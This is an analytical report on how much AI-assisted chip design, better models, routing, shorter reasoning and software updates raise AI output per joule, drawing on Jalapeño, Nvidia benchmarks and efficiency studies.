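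Google replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) that Cheng and colleagues had skipped pretraining, in which the network practises on other chips first, used far less computing power, stopped training too early and tested circuits for outdated manufacturing processes. These objections make the public test a poor guide to Google's internal system. However, Google did not release a pretrained network until September 2024, after that test. Its use of AlphaChip in working products shows that the layouts are good enough to manufacture, but not that the best conventional tools would have done worse. Even by Google's account, AlphaChip reduced wire length in selected blocks by an average of only a few per cent compared with the company's own engineers, which would change a data centre's output very little.

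### What AI agents could design in 2026

More recent systems use general language models and cover more design stages. Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026), in *Design Conductor*, gave their agent a 219-word description of a processor. In 12 hours, without human help, it wrote the RTL and the tests, corrected errors and produced several complete layouts that should run at 1.48 gigahertz. The developers compare the result to a low-cost Intel laptop processor from 2011. They had not manufactured the chip, so the speed is an estimate from design software.

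The processor also used RISC-V, an open instruction set with many public designs, and some people in the industry suggested that the underlying models had seen such designs in training. *Design Conductor 2.0* acknowledges this criticism, and also that the first version handled architecture and timing poorly and needed very precise specifications. The new version spent 80 hours designing an inference accelerator, which is closer to what a data centre needs.

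*PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 353 tasks in physical chip layout and found that their understanding of the concepts was far ahead of their ability to do the work with real design software.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported tests of successive models on two small open-source RISC-V processors. Each model tried to increase the number of instructions a processor could complete per second. OpenAI checked the outputs in simulation and measured speed on programs the models had not seen. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors. All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved the existing one, perhaps because a new design could leave out features that the test did not reward.

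The test is a poor guide to efficiency because it measured speed but not power use. A design could also be up to 16 times as large as the original without scoring zero. OpenAI says that tighter area limits and timing checks after physical layout would bring the test closer to commercial design.

### Jalapeño's design and timeline

OpenAI's Jalapeño is a better test of what AI adds to a commercial chip. OpenAI designed the chip, Broadcom handled its implementation and networking technology, and Celestica built the boards and racks. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) gives the dates for logic design, tape-out and first silicon.

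| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Hiring and early design work begin |
| February 2025 | Engineers start writing RTL |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| May 2026 | First chips arrive and run Codex |
| August 2026 | OpenAI publishes benchmark results |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
| 2027 | Production rises gradually, with most output late in the year |

OpenAI (2026) reports nine months from initial design to tape-out, which it believes is the fastest development cycle for any advanced chip of its kind. This matches the interval between the first RTL and tape-out. Shan and colleagues count from mid-2024 and get about 16 months, which they still consider extremely fast.

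OpenAI says its models helped engineers explore different circuits and shortened the design and checking cycles. Shan and colleagues accept that AI sped up the work, but they also credit heavy spending, practical design choices and a strong team. The engineers wrote more than half of the core in XLS, a hardware language with its own compiler, and reused some existing designs for the chip's external connections. Without a similar project that did not use AI, nobody can say how many of the months saved were due to AI.

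It is unclear whether OpenAI met its deployment target. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* describes the chip as "being deployed internally", which could refer to engineering samples. According to Reuters' *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips*, The Information reported on 1 December that OpenAI was in talks to install about 300 megawatts of the chips. Reuters could not confirm this. Neither report shows that Jalapeño was serving customers. Shan and colleagues had expected OpenAI to keep collecting reliability data with data-centre partners through January.

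The timeline limits what faster design could achieve. About 22 months separate the first RTL from the planned deployment, and only nine of them come before tape-out. If AI halved those nine months, the whole process would take 17.5 months, making it 1.26 times as fast. If AI eliminated them, the process would still take 13 months.

### From a better block to a better chip

Tom's Hardware reports that AI improved three circuits over OpenAI's human-designed baselines. The gain was 56% for a BF16 multiplier, which multiplies 16-bit numbers. It was 21% for an FP4 dot-product block, which multiplies and adds 4-bit numbers, and 10% for an FP32 accumulator, which keeps running totals in 32 bits. The article does not specify how much of each gain was in power, speed or area.

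The gains for larger units were smaller. In August, OpenAI said AI had cut 10% from the area of the matrix unit, which performs most of a model's arithmetic, and 8% from the area of the vector unit. In November, it reported reductions in standard-cell area of about 10% for the matrix unit and 13% for the vector unit. The later figures may exclude wiring and memory, which would explain the change for the vector unit. The November post also describes a redesigned multiplier that took up about 15% less cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two.

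The gain shrinks again for the whole chip, by Amdahl's law, because the multiplier uses only part of the chip's energy. The table assumes that the 56% means the multiplier uses 56% less energy, the most favourable reading for a company short of power. It shows how the chip's output per joule would depend on the multiplier's original share of the chip's energy.

| Multiplier's share of chip energy | Energy saved by the whole chip | Output per joule |
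|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1% | 1.01 times |
| 5% | 2.8% | 1.03 times |
| 10% | 5.6% | 1.06 times |
| 20% | 11.2% | 1.13 times |

If the 56% means the multiplier does 1.56 times as much work per joule, its energy use falls by only 36%, and every gain in the table is smaller.

The lower rows are unlikely for a single kind of arithmetic circuit. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) estimates that the logic for one multiplication and addition uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules, whereas a complete accelerator uses 10 to 100 picojoules per operation. Most of the difference is energy used to read memory and move data. A 16-bit multiplier may also perform few of the multiplications when a model runs mainly on 4-bit numbers, as two of Jalapeño's three test models did. The chips' rated power adds up to only about 56% of the racks' power draw,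 so a 2.8% saving in chip power would save about 1.6% of rack power.

Smaller circuits can also raise output by making room for more of them. If the matrix unit takes up 10% less area, about 11% more matrix hardware fits in the same space. That could raise prefill speed by up to 11% if the power limit allows it, but it would do little for decode, which usually waits for memory. Smaller circuits are worth more when a part otherwise would not fit. According to Tom's Hardware, AI made such a part fit once on Jalapeño, although OpenAI did not identify the circuit.

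### How Jalapeño compares with Nvidia's chips

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on InferenceX, a public benchmark run by SemiAnalysis. The prompts were about 8,000 tokens long and the answers about 1,000. The table gives peak throughput in tokens per second per kilowatt of rated chip power. The last column compares throughput per chip, which is the per-kilowatt figure multiplied by the chip's rated power (700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for GB200 and 1,400 for GB300).

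| Model | Nvidia chip | Jalapeño, per kW | Nvidia, per kW | Ratio per watt | Ratio per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7 | 0.83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5 | 0.77 |

Jalapeño therefore produces more per watt than the GB300 but less per chip. A company limited by electricity would prefer it, while one limited by the number of chips it can buy might not.

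OpenAI also reports that Jalapeño delivers 54 to 104 times as much throughput per kilowatt as the Nvidia system when both serve each user at the Nvidia system's top speed. At that speed, the Nvidia system handles very few requests at once, while Jalapeño can still serve many. The ratio is useful to a company selling an ultra-fast service, but it is a poor measure of a whole site's output because most of the site's work can run at lower speeds.

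The 1.5 to 1.9 range is also less certain than the precise token counts suggest. OpenAI supplied all the figures. Shan and colleagues watched the InferenceX runs in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the Jalapeño chip scored about as well as Nvidia's on school mathematics questions, but they did not run the full set of tests themselves. The models were not the newest open ones, and each request had a single turn. SemiAnalysis prefers its AgentX test, in which long, multi-turn conversations put more strain on caching and scheduling, but it had no AgentX results for Jalapeño.

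Rated chip power excludes cooling and the other equipment in the racks, but it may also overstate what the chips use, since Jalapeño stayed at or below 550 watts in OpenAI's tests. Shan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by counting all the power a site draws from its utility. By that measure, they still rank Jalapeño ahead of every other chip they have tested.

OpenAI ran both sides of the comparison without speculative decoding, though most operators would use it. According to their specifications, Jalapeño can perform about 870 four-bit operations for each byte it reads from memory, and the GB300 about 1,900. Speculative decoding uses idle arithmetic capacity, so it might help the GB300 more and narrow the gap. However, Shan and colleagues found that Jalapeño without speculative decoding beat the other chips even when they used it. They expect speculative decoding to cut Jalapeño's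 cost per token by a factor of 3 to 5, well above the energy gains that Ma and colleagues measured with larger batches.

The GB200 and GB300 are also the wrong comparison for a chip that will reach volume production in 2027, because Vera Rubin was already starting to ship in August 2026. OpenAI's post omits Vera Rubin, but Shan and colleagues compared it with Jalapeño. Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt than Vera Rubin did in the results that Nvidia and CoreWeave had published in July, and about the same number per dollar. Both systems had immature software, so their ranking could change.

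### How much of the advantage comes from AI

OpenAI's benchmark compares two complete products, so it cannot isolate the effect of AI-assisted design. Jalapeño has a different architecture, with 64 slices of processing cores that each have fast access to their own slice of memory. A dedicated network carries the most urgent data between them. The engineers also designed the chip for inference, so they did not need to raise its power rating to reach the arithmetic speeds that training demands.

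Jalapeño's manufacturing process and memory also give it advantages that are separate from any contribution AI made to its circuits. TSMC makes its compute die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, on the N3P process. Nvidia's Vera Rubin uses the same generation of process, but the GB200 and GB300 use an older one. Jalapeño has HBM4, the latest form of high-bandwidth memory, while its rivals in the test have HBM3E. According to Tom's Hardware's figures, for each kilowatt of rated power, Jalapeño can read 22 terabytes per second, compared with 5.7 for the GB300, and do about 1.8 times as many 4-bit operations.

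The area savings allow a rough estimate of that contribution. If OpenAI used all the space saved in the matrix unit for more matrix hardware, and throughput rose in proportion, AI would account for a factor of 1.11. The remaining factor of roughly 1.35 to 1.7 would come from elsewhere. The estimate excludes any power the smaller circuits saved, for which OpenAI gives no figure, and any help AI gave with the architecture. AI-written kernels may also have raised the benchmark results, but they count as software.

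OpenAI's work with AMD is better evidence because the models changed circuits within existing designs. In November, OpenAI reported improvements in power, performance and area (PPA) of up to 14% over heavily optimised versions of blocks in AMD's flagship graphics chip. It describes this as about a year of progress in less than five months. AMD confirmed single-digit gains in key blocks of its next main processor and has already sent some of the graphics chip changes for manufacture. The 14% figure is the best result, and neither company reports a gain for a complete chip. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* notes that OpenAI did not name the models it used.

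Later versions of a chip may bring larger gains. Shan and colleagues report that a revised Jalapeño, which was already in the factory in August, should deliver about 25% more performance per watt than the version OpenAI tested. If the benchmark result improved by the full 25%, the range would rise to about 1.9 to 2.4. They do not say how much of the revision is due to AI.

### Getting new chips into existing buildings

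A better chip raises a site's output only as fast as the operator can install it. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the useful life of a data-centre chip at about five years. If an operator moves a fifth of its power each year to new chips that produce 1.7 times as much per watt, the site's output rises by 14% in the first year. The full 1.7-fold increase takes five years, though the chips available in later years would probably be better.

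Lower electricity bills are rarely a reason to replace chips sooner. In August 2023, an Nvidia H100 cost about $30,000, and Ho and colleagues calculate that running it for five years costs about $3,000 in electricity. A replacement that did the same work with half the energy would save at most $1,500. Early replacement makes sense mainly at a site that has no spare power and has customers waiting, because the electricity used by each old chip could earn more running a new one.

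The operator also has to obtain the chips. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that factories can often start making a new chip design without delay, but producing a large stock takes many months. Improvements to the manufacturing process take longer, since chipmakers must first build new machines and install them. AI-assisted design can help a company use its share of factory capacity better, but it does not create more capacity. Jalapeño and Vera Rubin need the same class of TSMC process and the same type of memory, so they draw on the same scarce supplies.

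The 300-megawatt deployment in The Information's report could power up to 240,000 Jalapeño chips, at 160 kilowatts for each pair of racks with 128 chips. Each chip has 216 GB of HBM4, so together they would need about 52 million GB. On DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, Jalapeño's peak output per gigabyte of memory is only 2% to 11% higher than that of a GB300, which has 288 GB. A company short of memory rather than power would therefore gain much less from Jalapeño than the headline figures suggest.

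Older buildings may also need new cooling and power distribution. Suppose a hypothetical hall has 4 megawatts of power and space for 100 racks of 40 kilowatts each. It could supply enough power for 25 pairs of Jalapeño racks, which would fill half the floor. But the rack that holds the accelerators draws about 130 kilowatts, more than three times what the hall can power or cool in one position. The operator would probably have to install liquid cooling and heavier electrical connections, and close part of the hall during the work. Such projects compete with new construction, where the cooling can be designed for the chips from the start. OpenAI is reportedly considering a data centre for Jalapeño that SB Energy still has to build out with borrowed money.

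### How much room physics leaves

Present chips use CMOS, the standard transistor technology, and remain well short of its theoretical limits. Ho and colleagues estimate the minimum energy of a single arithmetic operation from its two main parts, switching transistors and charging wires:

energy per operation = *Q* × *N*ₜ + *C* × *L* × *N*𝓌 × *V*²

*Q* is the energy needed to switch one transistor, and *N*ₜ is the number of switches per operation. *C* is the electrical capacitance of a metre of wire, *L* is the average wire length, *N*𝓌 is the number of wires charged, and *V* is the voltage. For a 4-bit operation, the researchers assume 30 to 3,000 switches and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts today. They sampled many random values from ranges like these and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule.

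To compare this limit with the H100, they convert it to 16-bit operations. The circuitry for a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divide by 16 and get 2.9 × 10¹⁴. The H100 achieves about 1.4 × 10¹², so the central estimate leaves room for a 207-fold improvement, with a range of about 50-fold to 1,000-fold. If the efficiency of graphics chips kept doubling every 2.7 years, as it had over the previous 15 years, a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years.

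This limit applies to arithmetic, so it doesn't carry over directly to tokens per watt. Ho and colleagues base their minimum wire length on the arithmetic unit alone, which leaves out the longer distances that data travels to and from memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the energy of one memory access at roughly a thousand times that of an arithmetic operation, using figures for an old manufacturing process, and notes that the gap has not narrowed in line with improvements in logic. By the GH200 figures that Ma and colleagues cite, reading a byte takes 93 picojoules, and the ten or so operations that a single user's decode performs on it take 5 picojoules. Making arithmetic 207 times as efficient would therefore raise that user's output per joule by only about 5%. For a large batch that does 316 operations per byte, output per joule would rise by a factor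 of about 2.7. Larger gains would also require memory access to use less energy.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), written for the research group Forethought, estimates that chips could improve about 100-fold within the current CMOS paradigm. This figure is from Ho and colleagues, rounded to the nearest power of ten, so it is not independent support for their estimate. For chips beyond CMOS, the paper uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature, a joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. The paper assumes that one 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits, which gives a limit of 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's best chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, so the total room for improvement is roughly a millionfold, including the first factor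 of 100.

The millionfold figure depends heavily on how many bits each operation is assumed to erase. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) treats a direct comparison with Landauer's limit as only qualitative, because a single arithmetic operation involves many bit operations. If each operation erased 300 bits instead of 10, the remaining room for improvement would fall to about 100,000-fold. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond the limit. Most of the millionfold gain would need technology that no data centre uses. Davidson and colleagues present their estimates as a rough research note.

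Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026), in *Photons = Tokens*, report a much larger gap, a factor of 5 × 10¹⁹. They divide the energy that a model uses for one token, about 1.8 joules, by the minimum energy needed to erase 12 bits. They estimate that a token carries only 3 to 5 bits of information, but use 12 as a working figure for the computation that generates it. A model performs around 10¹² operations to generate one token, and the calculation assumes that a perfect computer could produce the same token without that work.

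Dividing by the 10¹² operations leaves a gap of about 5 × 10⁷ per operation. This is still larger than the millionfold estimate, mainly because Litowitz and colleagues use the energy of a working service, including memory access and cooling, while Davidson and colleagues use the efficiency of the best chips. Better hardware could close part of this gap, but the factor of 10¹² could shrink only if models needed fewer operations per token.

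## How much useful work each token does

A better chip uses less energy for each operation, while a better model finishes a job with fewer operations. Tokens per joule leaves out the gain from a better model. For a fixed set of tasks, the output that matters to customers is:

*tasks solved per joule = tokens per joule × share of attempts that succeed ÷ tokens per attempt*

Models differ widely on all three terms. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) measured the energy that chips used while open models ran standard benchmarks. Among the 29 set-ups that solved at least 80% of the problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the energy per correct answer ranged from 1.5 to 50 watt-hours. Some of that 33-fold range comes from differences in hardware, but on any one reference platform, tokens per attempt still varied by a factor of 6 to 14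 between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and energy per token by a factor of 3 to 10. Tokens per attempt and energy per token were almost unrelated, so ranking models by token count alone put about a fifth of all pairs in the wrong order.

Extra tokens often add little accuracy. On the hardest questions in *ThermoQA* (2026), a test of thermodynamics, Anthropic's Opus model used up to 53,000 tokens per question, while Google's Gemini used fewer than 3,000. Opus scored about 6 percentage points higher.

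### Smaller models and fewer active weights

The effect of distillation, which trains small models to imitate large ones, is hard to isolate because developers usually improve the architecture, data and training method at the same time. The closest figure covers small models as a group. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) tested models that use at most 20 billion weights per token. The best such model in April 2024 matched or beat a 235-billion-weight model on 28% of chat requests, and the best in August 2025 did so on 78%, according to an AI judge. The team's online summary, also called *Intelligence Per Watt*, names distillation as one cause of the progress in small models but leaves measuring its share to future work.

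Yang and Armour's tests give a rough measure of how much energy mixture-of-experts models save by activating fewer weights. On a machine with eight H100 chips serving single requests, a mixture-of-experts model with 12 billion active weights used 9.8 joules per token, and a dense model with 70 billion weights used 33. The dense model activated 5.8 times as many weights but used only 3.4 times as much energy. The two models differ in quality, so the saving at equal quality could be larger or smaller.

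A small model loses its efficiency advantage if it needs many more tokens. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2025), in *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies*, tested Llama models on multiple-choice questions. The model with 1 billion weights used 120 to 150 times as much energy when it reasoned step by step as when it answered directly with a single token. When both models answered directly, one with 8 billion weights used only 35% to 65% more energy than the small one. On computer science questions, reasoning raised the small model's accuracy from 38% to 43%, while the larger model reached 56% without it. *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026) likewise reports that larger models with short answers performed better and responded sooner than small models with long reasoning.

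### Sending easy requests to small models

A router lets a company reserve its large model for the requests that need it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80 million requests, with four small models on Apple's M4 Max chip and Qwen3-235B on an Nvidia H200. They compared several routers with a baseline that sent every request to the large model.

| Router | Energy saved | Requests per joule |
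|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% | 1.9 times |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% | 2.8 times |
| Always right | 80.4% | 5.1 times |

The researchers consider 80% a realistic target. Most of the saving comes from using smaller models, because the Apple chip is less efficient than the H200. But the simulation assumes the large model handles every request the router misdirects, so that quality doesn't fall. The large model also served only 16 requests at a time. An operator with batches of several hundred already uses less energy per request, so it would save less unless it could run the small models in large batches too.

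The gain also depends on what customers ask. With small models of up to 20 billion weights, perfect routing saved 89% of the energy on chat requests but only 68% on reasoning questions. A company whose customers mainly use AI for difficult technical work has fewer easy requests to send to small models.

### Shorter reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some of those steps are unnecessary. *Hierarchical Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a method that makes a model organise its reasoning into a hierarchy. The method shortened responses by 13.9% to 46.3% and improved average accuracy. At those lengths, the same number of tokens would cover 1.16 to 1.86 times as many responses. The method barely shortened the responses of one model that had no separate reasoning mode, because they were already short.

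Developers can also train models to be concise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training with a length penalty, so that the shorter of two equally correct solutions earns a higher reward. After this training, the model used fewer tokens to match its earlier performance on a software-engineering test.

Shortening a model's reasoning can reduce energy use proportionally more than it reduces tokens, because tokens late in a long answer take more energy to generate. In four set-ups that Yang and Armour examined, the energy per token rose by a factor of 2.0 to 4.9 between the first 8,000 tokens and the last 8,000. As the KV caches grew, the chips had room for fewer users but drew only slightly less power. If tokens in the second half of an answer took twice as much energy as those in the first, removing the second half would halve the tokens but cut the energy to a third.

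### Intelligence per watt

Saad-Falcon and colleagues at Stanford University and Together AI also measured progress in models and chips together, in a study they published in November 2025 and have since revised. Their metric, intelligence per watt, is a model's average accuracy divided by the average power the chip draws while the model answers. They tested more than 20 models, mainly from the Qwen3, GPT-OSS, Gemma 3 and Granite 4.0 families, on about a million chat and reasoning queries. The chips included Apple's M4 Max, Nvidia workstation cards and data-centre accelerators from Nvidia, AMD and SambaNova.

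To measure the trend, the study paired a leading local model from each year with a local chip. The last column shows the power draw, calculated by dividing accuracy by accuracy per watt.

| Year | Model and chip | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B on Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
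| 2025 | GPT-OSS 120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose by a factor of 5.3 in two years. The researchers attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips, which multiply to 5.3. But this split seems to follow from the definition of the metric. Accuracy, the numerator, rose by a factor of 3.1, which matches the "model" factor, and implied power, the denominator, fell by a factor of 1.7, which matches the "hardware" factor.

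This makes the 1.7 a doubtful measure of hardware progress, because a chip's power draw also depends on the model it runs. On the same M4 Max, Qwen3-32B reached 69.5% accuracy, almost the same as GPT-OSS 120B, but its accuracy per watt was only 0.00197. That implies a power draw of 353 watts, more than the 2023 card used. With Qwen3-32B as the 2025 model, the total gain would have been 2.5 and the hardware factor below 1.

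Accuracy per watt also ignores how long an answer takes, so a slow chip that draws little power can score well. On a set of multi-step computer tasks, the model MiniMax-M2.5 achieved 3.7 times as much accuracy per watt on the M4 Max as on a machine with eight H100 chips. But the M4 Max took 11 times as long, so it achieved only a third as much accuracy per joule.

The relevant figure for a site with limited power is the one per joule. The researchers report that it rose 18-fold over 16 months, the product of a factor of about 3 from models and 5.9 from hardware. The hardware factor is larger because newer chips finish sooner.

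The trend was measured on chips serving one request at a time, which is its main limit for data centres. Serving single requests is normal for a personal computer, but it wastes most of a data-centre chip's capacity. Increasing the batch on an Nvidia B200 from 1 request to 64 raised accuracy per joule by a factor of 11 to 20, about as much as the 16 months of progress did. Qwen3-8B was more efficient than GPT-OSS 120B with one request but less efficient with 64. An operator that already uses large batches therefore can't assume it would have made the same gains.

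### No detectable trend in energy per benchmark point

Yang and Armour's October 2026 study is closer to data-centre conditions. They tested 86 versions of open models, released between July 2024 and August 2026, on seven benchmarks covering knowledge, science, mathematics, coding, tool use and following instructions. Some models can answer with or without extended reasoning. They counted these modes separately, which gave 134 set-ups. They sent each machine more requests than it could handle at once, so that it always ran the largest batch it could. They used six types of machine and chose one as the reference for each of three model sizes.

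Newer models scored higher, but energy per benchmark point showed no detectable trend. The best estimates are that it rose by a factor of 1.18, 1.77 and 1.07 per year on the three reference machines. Yang and Armour state that all three 95% intervals include 1, which would mean no change, but they don't give the endpoints. The differences between models were far larger than these yearly changes. On one machine, the least efficient set-up used 114 times as much energy per point as the most efficient.

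They also compared models with their direct successors of about the same size. Across 30 such pairs, the median energy per point fell by only 3%. Without extended reasoning, the newer models scored 7.6 points higher for about the same energy. With extended reasoning, they scored 1.3 points lower and used 6% less energy.

The paper advises caution about these trends because its sample is not random and contains few models from before mid-2025. The sample also excludes closed commercial models and open models with more than 400 billion weights, so the result may not apply to the largest AI companies.

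### How both findings can hold

The Stanford trend follows one leading model and chip per year, while the Oxford trend averages many models on fixed hardware, so it can stay flat while the best models improve. In the Oxford data, the lowest energy per point fell by factors of 32, 12 and 5 on the three reference machines, relative to the oldest set-ups. An operator can choose the most efficient model, so the best results matter more than the average. But the latest of these lows dates from April 2026, and the models released over the next four months did not beat it.

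The two metrics also treat long reasoning differently. A model that raises its score by reasoning ten times as long improves its accuracy per watt, because the chip doesn't have to draw more power, but it may use more energy per benchmark point. Part of the Stanford model factor could therefore come from longer answers, whose extra energy use counts against a model in the Oxford metric.

The Oxford result is also too uncertain to rule out steady progress. A 3.1-fold gain in two years would mean that energy per point fell by 43% a year. Yang and Armour don't give the endpoints of their intervals, so we can't tell whether the intervals exclude such a fall.

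Their data do show that many operators could save energy by choosing a different model. Of the 82 set-ups in their main comparison, 61 were less efficient than another that scored at least as well, and the median one of these used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy. An operator can make this saving only once, and a company that already serves its most efficient model can't make it at all.

### More tokens per task

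Reasoning models and agents have the opposite effect. Yang and Armour compared 44 set-ups with extended reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the median score by 4.5 points, but eight set-ups scored lower with it, some because the models reached the limit on answer length before they finished. In every size class, a model without extended reasoning came within five points of the best score while using between a sixth and a quarter of the energy.

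Agents use many more tokens because they work in steps and reread the growing record of their work at each one. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026), a study of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark, models read 10 million to 62 million tokens to complete about 50 tasks, or 200,000 to 1.2 million per task. The text the models wrote made up only 1% to 3% of the total. Many of these tokens take little compute because of prefix caching, though the share that came from the cache ranged from 4% to 90%.

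Managing the record better can save some of these tokens. *Stable Geometry with Divergent Task Evidence for Efficient Long-Horizon Agent Compression* (2026) reports a compression method that cut an agent's use from 2.69 million tokens per task to 2.11 million, a factor of 1.27. This reduction is much smaller than the increase from a chatbot's few thousand tokens to an agent's millions.

Growth in tokens per task can cancel most of a gain in tokens per joule. Suppose that a site produces 10 million tokens per second and each task takes 1,000 tokens, so that it completes 10,000 tasks per second. Better software and chips then raise its output tenfold from the same power, to 100 million tokens per second. If each task now takes 5,000 tokens, the site completes 20,000 tasks per second:

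10 ÷ 5 = 2

A tenfold increase in tokens per joule has only doubled the number of tasks completed per joule, because each task uses five times as many tokens. If the longer tasks also raised the average energy per token by half, the gain in tasks per joule would shrink to a factor of 1.33.

### When extra tokens buy harder tasks

This calculation assumes the tasks stay the same, but the extra tokens used in longer reasoning may let a model do work it couldn't do before. Suppose, in another invented example, that a model solves 2% of a set of hard problems when it answers directly and 60% when it uses five times as many tokens. It then solves six times as many problems per token. With ten times as many tokens per joule, the site would solve 60 times as many of these problems with the same power.

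The reply is strongest for problems that a model rarely solves without reasoning. Because reasoning uses 3.7 times the energy, it gives more correct answers per joule only if it raises the success rate more than 3.7-fold, which is impossible when the model already solves more than 27% of the problems without reasoning. Customers may still want the reasoning, because a wrong answer can cost them more than the electricity.

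Measurements also suggest that reasoning helps mainly on certain tasks. Yang and Armour found that models with low scores gained the most from it. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), an analysis of 151 benchmark runs, reports that reasoning is more worthwhile on problems that need several dependent steps than on tests of recall or tests on which models already score almost perfectly. Wilhelm and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning nearly quadrupled their small model's accuracy in mathematics but raised it by only 1% in the humanities.

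Longer reasoning has become more useful over time, but it still has diminishing returns, even on hard problems. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) plotted the scores of leading models against the number of tokens they used. For every half-year of releases, the curve flattened as models used more tokens. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks they kept improving up to larger token budgets.

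The energy needed to gain the last few points varies widely between models. When Yang and Armour doubled the length limit for the final time, each extra point on AIME took one model 1 watt-hour per attempt and another 239. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that agents' accuracy on coding tasks often peaked at a moderate cost and fell at the highest, which suggests that the most expensive attempts were often unproductive searches.

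A company can also reduce tokens per task by spending more on training. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, better-trained models needed 111,000 tokens to reach a certain score on a science benchmark, while models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. That is about 14 times as many, although he describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times. The difference in energy use may be less than 14-fold, because models with less training compute are often smaller and use less energy per token. A developer pays for extra training once but saves tokens on every request, so the extra training is more worthwhile for companies with many users.

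## What whole-system measurements show

Measuring a complete service at two dates avoids guessing how separate gains overlap. The most direct evidence comes from comparing the same chips running the same model before and after a software update, which shows what an operator could gain from hardware it already owns. Figures for company fleets cover more kinds of improvement, but more conditions change between measurements. Comparisons between chip generations include gains that require new hardware, and prices depend on business decisions as well as efficiency.

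### The same chips with newer software

Two public benchmarks track the same hardware over time. The industry consortium MLCommons publishes MLPerf results about every six months, from tests that chip makers and cloud companies run themselves under common rules. SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX continuously and records a system's total output at a range of response speeds (tokens per second for each user).

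NVIDIA compared its GB300 racks' results in the MLPerf rounds of September 2025 and April 2026. In the offline test, the system has all its requests at the start and only total output matters. In the server test, requests arrive over time and the system must meet limits on response time. The table gives tokens per second per chip.

| Model and test | September 2025 | April 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
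| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21 |

On DeepSeek-R1, the racks' server output, which has to meet response-time limits, was at first half of their offline output. Six months later it was 82%. The 2.77-fold gain in server output is therefore the 1.68-fold offline gain multiplied by about 1.65 from handling the limits better. NVIDIA attributes the improvement to faster kernels, fewer separate kernels and a more even division of prompts among the chips. Handling the limits better could now raise server output by at most another factor of 1.22, which would make it equal to offline output.

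The 2.77-fold gain came from the cloud company Nebius. CoreWeave, another cloud company, reports a similar offline gain of 1.6-fold over the same two rounds, but a server gain of only 2-fold. For the next round, in September 2026, NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports software gains of up to 1.6-fold but doesn't name the test. If it was the DeepSeek-R1 server test, the total gain for the year would be about 4.4-fold, most of it in the first six months.

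InferenceX shows even more clearly that the gain depends on the starting point. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracks a large open model from its release in late April 2026. On Nvidia's B200, with each user receiving 50 tokens per second, output rose about 1.7 times by 5 June, from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt. SemiAnalysis allots each B200 a fixed 2.17 kilowatts, including cooling and other overheads, so the figure measures output per megawatt of reserved power. The saving in energy used could differ.

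On AMD's MI355X, output from the same model rose more than 100-fold in 26 days. At first each user received one or two tokens per second, because the software used slow general-purpose code for many operations. AMD's engineers replaced that code with optimized kernels and switched part of the model from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. The original service was too slow to offer customers, so most of the gain came from making the model usable on the chip.

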